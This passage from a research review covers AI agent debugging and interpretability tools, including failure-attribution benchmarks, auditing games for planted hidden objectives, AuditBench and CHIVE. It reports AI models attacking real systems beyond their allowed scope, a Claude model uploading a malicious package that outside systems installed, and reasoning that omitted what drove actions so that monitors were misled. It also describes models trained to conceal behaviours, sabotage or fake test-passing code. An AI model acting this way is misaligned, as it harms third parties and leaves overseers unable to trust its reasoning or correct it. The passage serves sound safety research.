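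On long runs, the tools are much less reliable. With the best method in LongRCA Bench, a developer who read the suggested step and five steps on each side would find the annotated step 37% of the time. That is still much less reading than 156 steps, provided the developer knows that the suggestion will usually be wrong. The method named the responsible agent correctly in 51% of runs, compared with 40% for always naming the agent most often at fault in each source of runs.

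People disagree about these failures too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Expert reviewers later settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the final labels are probably more consistent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper argues that language models score badly because benchmarks accept only one answer. This probably explains part of the low scores, but 24% is still well below the agreement between annotators in LongRCA Bench.

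In and colleagues suggest listing every step that at least one expert considers faulty and ranking the steps by how many experts agree. This suits debugging better than a single verdict, since a developer can try correcting several steps. Measuring whether a diagnosis leads to improvement is better still. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with that system's usual method.

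All of these benchmarks assume that an agent made a mistake at some step, but the task itself may be defective, for example because a test rejects correct answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that distinguishes agent mistakes from task defects by running code and tests in a copy of the environment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its best version scored 0.83, close to the 0.93 for agreement between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

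*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning the same case while changing only the agent, the program around it or the environment, and checking whether the failure persists. In the hotel example, a developer could switch only the model. If several models book the wrong night, supplying the missing information is a more promising fix than changing the model. The work also advises leaving the cause unresolved when the record can't establish it, and noting which observation is missing.

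### The model's reasoning as a log

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it to find out why an agent did something. This reasoning is less dependable than an ordinary log, which prints the actual value of whatever the programmer chose to inspect. A model generates its reasoning as text, and nothing guarantees that the text mentions what determined the action. But the text also becomes part of the model's input for the rest of its output, so the reasoning can influence what the agent does.

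A model's reasoning is likely to be most informative when the model can't do the task without it, as in a long calculation that requires writing down intermediate results. Models need it for fewer tasks as they improve, which was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026. Anthropic had also warned in its September assessment that models don't always put all their thinking into their reasoning, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

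The incidents in that assessment show what can happen when investigators rely on written reasoning. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so the model could reach the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

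Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation, so the models seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

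### Testing the agent's explanation

Anthropic used several methods to check whether Mythos 5 had really mistaken the internet for a simulation. It first showed the output of each tool call to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

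This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but the gap exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original reasoning did not address the issue for 27% of actions. The original model had also been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for some doubt, though a weaker one as the evidence accumulated.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Its answers depended on when and how Anthropic asked. Soon after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged a possible real effect in up to 88% of answers, but that share later fell almost to zero. Describing the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read raised the rate from 13% to 27%. An agent's answers about its own behaviour are therefore weak evidence by themselves,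 since a developer who asked only once could have got either answer.

The most informative experiments changed the transcript and ran the model again from that point. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. With these signs, the model wrote in its reasoning that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without them. If the model had proceeded because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it proceed less often. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

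In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked several companies' systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it:

| Start of the model's reasoning | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.5% |
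| Neutral statement | 14% |
| States that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| States that the environment is real | 100% |

Here the written reasoning clearly could control the action, so a developer shouldn't dismiss such text as irrelevant to what the model does, though the experiment doesn't show that the model's own reasoning was complete. For Mythos 5, a hedged remark that the target might be real had little effect. The two results are compatible if a model acts on firm conclusions but not on passing doubts.

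Reruns also have weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. The earlier harmful actions also remained in the transcript, which may have encouraged the model to continue. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages. Tools that read the models' activations found weak signs of unstated doubts, but Anthropic did not consider these decisive.

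From this, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read agents' reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, but they caught the other two incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth.

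The experiments also identified faults outside the models. None of the prompts had specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A single line in the original prompt might therefore have had little effect over a run of more than 1,800 actions. The internal research model had no approved way to abandon a task that had become impossible. When Anthropic added one, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its intended target had gone offline.

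Anthropic had less success finding out how training had produced the biased reasoning, and did not identify a definite root cause. The same kind of reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced it on a separate test, which may explain why newer Claude models do better.

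## Testing whether the tools improve prediction and diagnosis

A tool can give accurate information about a model without helping anyone debug it. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare investigators who have the tool with similar investigators who don't, and call the difference uplift:

uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it)

Success can mean finding a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model, or correctly predicting what the model will do when someone edits its input. A planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer to check against, as the planted faults did in the studies of heat maps. But deliberate training may leave traces that an accidental fault wouldn't, so a tool that finds planted behaviours might miss natural ones. Researchers can test prediction on natural behaviours, because they can make the edit and see how the model responds.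 However, an investigator who correctly predicts the effect of an edit may not know which training data or reward caused the behaviour.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. The model was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes. It had learned from an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, and the researchers trained it to act on 47 of them while concealing the reason. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can play the game again once they know the answer.

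AI agents can play the auditing game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the agent had to discover that the model's odd habits were connected because the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

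This is a large relative gain, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped them connect an odd habit to the motive behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

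How much the NLA helped also depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search the text from the model's first stage of training, the NLA gave no benefit, because they found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could also search the data from later stages did worse. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from those stages, and mostly looked there. So a wrong expectation about where faults come from can outweigh the advantage of more data.

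Activation oracles have also done well on planted secrets, though not equally well on all of them. Besides the models that hid a word, Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of model that kept secrets. Their oracle beat earlier activation-based methods by much less on models that followed hidden instructions (59% against 52%) than on models that hid a word. On two of the three tasks, it matched or beat the best method that did not use activations, which simply had the model complete a user's message that began to reveal the secret.

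### AuditBench

Results from one or two models may reflect how researchers trained those models, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit the behaviour when asked. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models, one for each combination of methods.

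The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on every model. At the end of a run the agent listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
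| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. With a helper model writing the prompts, this technique succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, so the average for the models trained on conversations was only about 31%. The difference is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar documents when it continues raw text. Accidental faults are unlikely to come with documents that describe them, so the 58%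 probably overstates how well the technique would work on them.

The effect of activation tools also depended on the model's training. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

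Some results differed greatly from the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. It also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used a helper model. However, this was one of the 12 models on which the team had tuned its tools. No activation tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when it could have the model write the user's messages, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

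AuditBench's scoring is also generous, because a developer with ten guesses, one of them right, would still have to find out which. Every model had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm about a normal model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include normal models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of normal models would still have a 0.7², or 49%, chance of clearing both.

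### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools' output by itself, giving it to a language model and asking whether it was enough to guess the behaviour or at least contained strong evidence. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

Agents often left tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose how the model's answer began, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. This explains much of the benefit of the helper model, which wrote dozens of varied prompts each time the agent called the tool.

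Misleading output also drew agents away from better strategies. Steering towards honesty made models confess to bad behaviours they did not have, and agents followed up these false leads. Agents that read records of automated conversations questioned the model directly only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the records, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents with the records more often identified a model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But their success with a model that cared strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

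Finally, agents failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more cheerful as conversations went on. This was described directly in the records, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Recognising that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of that behaviour in the first place, so a tool can look informative to researchers who already know the answer.

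### Natural behaviours and CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The team included developers of both activation oracles and NLAs, so it had little reason to want the tools to fail. Its system, CHIVE, finds and investigates odd behaviour in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
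2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

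In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
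| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest the limits of a range, and that Gemma relied on this suggestion instead of its own correct arithmetic. The drop from 26 mistakes to 1 is far too large to be chance, but the drop to 73% could be chance because each percentage comes from only 30 responses. An investigation like this costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, so CHIVE is itself a practical tool for debugging behaviour that a developer can reproduce.

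### No gain over reading the transcript

To test other tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims. One claim was that renaming max and min to a and b would change how often Gemma makes the mistake. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out the cases in between. A second AI agent, the predictor, read the original transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

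The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
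| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two considerably lowered Gemini's. The researchers also found no gain with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of tool calls did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool.

The NLA's descriptions did change the predictor's verdict on 10% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit won't matter". These changes raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%, so overall accuracy fell by about two points.

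In one such case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma used "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, the predictor had judged the claim correctly because it had noticed that "xqc" appeared only in that default.

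Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what a model represents but not what causes its behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already learn from the transcript. Adding them to the predictor's estimates improved the score by 0.001.

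### Explaining the conflict

Activation tools clearly helped in some auditing games but not with natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training makes planted behaviours show up as out-of-place concepts. For example, a model trained to keep the word "gold" secret may represent gold in its activations when the conversation has nothing to do with it, and an investigator can look for this. In the max/min case, the cause was in the prompt, so a tool's descriptions of the activations, such as "parameter names" and "a range of numbers", would not look unusual.

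*Pando* can help check this explanation because it combines planted behaviours with prediction. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each rule depended on one to four of ten facts in the prompt. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted 90 others. The behaviour was planted, but the prompt contained every fact the rule used, so there was no out-of-place concept to find.

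When the models gave no reasons for their decisions, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool. SAEs, the logit lens and a method for tracing features through the network did not reliably improve on this. Gradient attributions raised accuracy to 77.9%, and a refined version raised it to 79.7%. The gradient scores largely reflected whether a fact was part of the rule, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which fact it was. These results fit the explanation from CHIVE, although Pando did not include activation oracles or NLAs, and CHIVE did not include gradients.

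Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to give true reasons. For these, simply asking was the best method, with an accuracy of 81.8% against 73.0% for the decisions alone. An experiment that doesn't try asking can therefore credit a tool with information that was freely available. They proved a limit on what a tool can add for the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is how much information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the investigator already has. If the output only repeats the transcript, I is zero, and even a perfect investigator gains nothing from it.

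The two sets of results also conflict less than their main findings suggest. In AuditBench, activation tools did not help on average for three of the four groups of models, so planting a behaviour does not by itself make it easy to read. The tasks also differ. In an auditing game the investigator has to think of a hypothesis, while in CHIVE the hypothesis is given and the task is to judge whether it is right, so a tool could help with the first task but not the second.

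Karvonen and colleagues doubt that developers need the tools even to generate hypotheses. They described the behaviours from four published NLA case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving the causes, and asked each model ten times for five guesses at the cause. For the model that answered English prompts in Russian, Opus 4.1 named the mistranslated training data among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. For the ignored tool result, both named the right cause first every time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A developer with five plausible guesses also still needs a reason to pursue one of them, and the repeated mentions of Russian provided that reason. But asking a chatbot for hypotheses costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do that before running an NLA.

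The evidence so far supports using activation readers to look for something missing from the transcript, such as a concealed motive, but not using them to decide which part of a prompt caused a behaviour.

### What the prediction test leaves out

Anyone who can run the model can make an edit and see what it does, so predicting the result has no practical value in itself. Karvonen and colleagues use prediction as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. It may be a poor stand-in, because CHIVE selects behaviours whose causes a clean edit can reveal, while developers may need activation readers most when no such edit exists. The researchers also filtered out claims with vague causes or with results they could not reproduce, though the tools did not help on the full set of 4,433 claims either.

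Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's activations but not change them. They excluded steering and similar methods because the correct answer is itself the result of an intervention. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one that could steer the model would come close to doing so. This restriction keeps the test fair, but it excludes the kind of intervention that made the earlier case studies convincing, such as editing an NLA's description and seeing Claude change its rhyme. The results therefore cover only what an investigator can learn from reading activations.

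Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve, since some effects may be impossible to foresee. The information a predictor needs could also be in the activations in a form that current tools don't reveal, or exist only in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge. It bases this on the CHIVE results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

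### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict from its own transcripts whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, using about 37,000 questions with known answers. They did the same with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, using investigations it had carried out on itself. Both models improved substantially on new investigations and came close to the score of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

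The training also carried over to a different kind of question. The researchers took online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to the prompt. They asked each model whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, the smaller Qwen model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

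The study found no evidence that the models had learned to examine their own internal workings. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when trained on the data about Llama. The models had probably learned general patterns in the target's behaviour, which any model can learn from enough examples.

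Developers would get more from an explanation in the model's own words, since it might mention a cause they hadn't considered. When models were trained to give such explanations, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because the models confidently described specific edits that often did not have the stated effect.

### AI agents and people as investigators

Nearly all these results come from AI agents. An agent can repeat an investigation hundreds of times with and without a tool, whereas the AgentStepper study had only 11 people looking for bugs. But an agent may have read about an auditing game during training and already know the answer, so new models will need to be tested on new games.

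A tool may help an agent more or less than it helps a person. Opus 4.8 can read a long transcript closely and already predicts the effect of most edits, which leaves less for a tool to add. A developer who skims the same transcript might benefit from an NLA's description that contains nothing new to Opus. The finding that explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones makes this plausible, although the weak predictors were also language models. Agents can also read far more tool output than people, so a tool that requires reading thousands of descriptions may be of little use to a person working alone.

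The reasons for the tool-to-agent gap probably apply to people to some extent. A tool's output also misled the data scientists who invented stories to justify nonsensical charts, and the engineers who seldom tested their hypotheses also left useful methods unused. But these effects could be much larger or smaller in people than in agents. Even among agents, the same NLA barely affected two predictors and badly misled a third.

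There is too little human evidence on activation readers to settle this. Three of four teams won an auditing game, but that result doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Karvonen and colleagues have released CHIVE's claims, which would make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could show developers a transcript and a proposed edit, give a randomly chosen half of the developers an activation reader, and compare both groups' predictions with the measured results.
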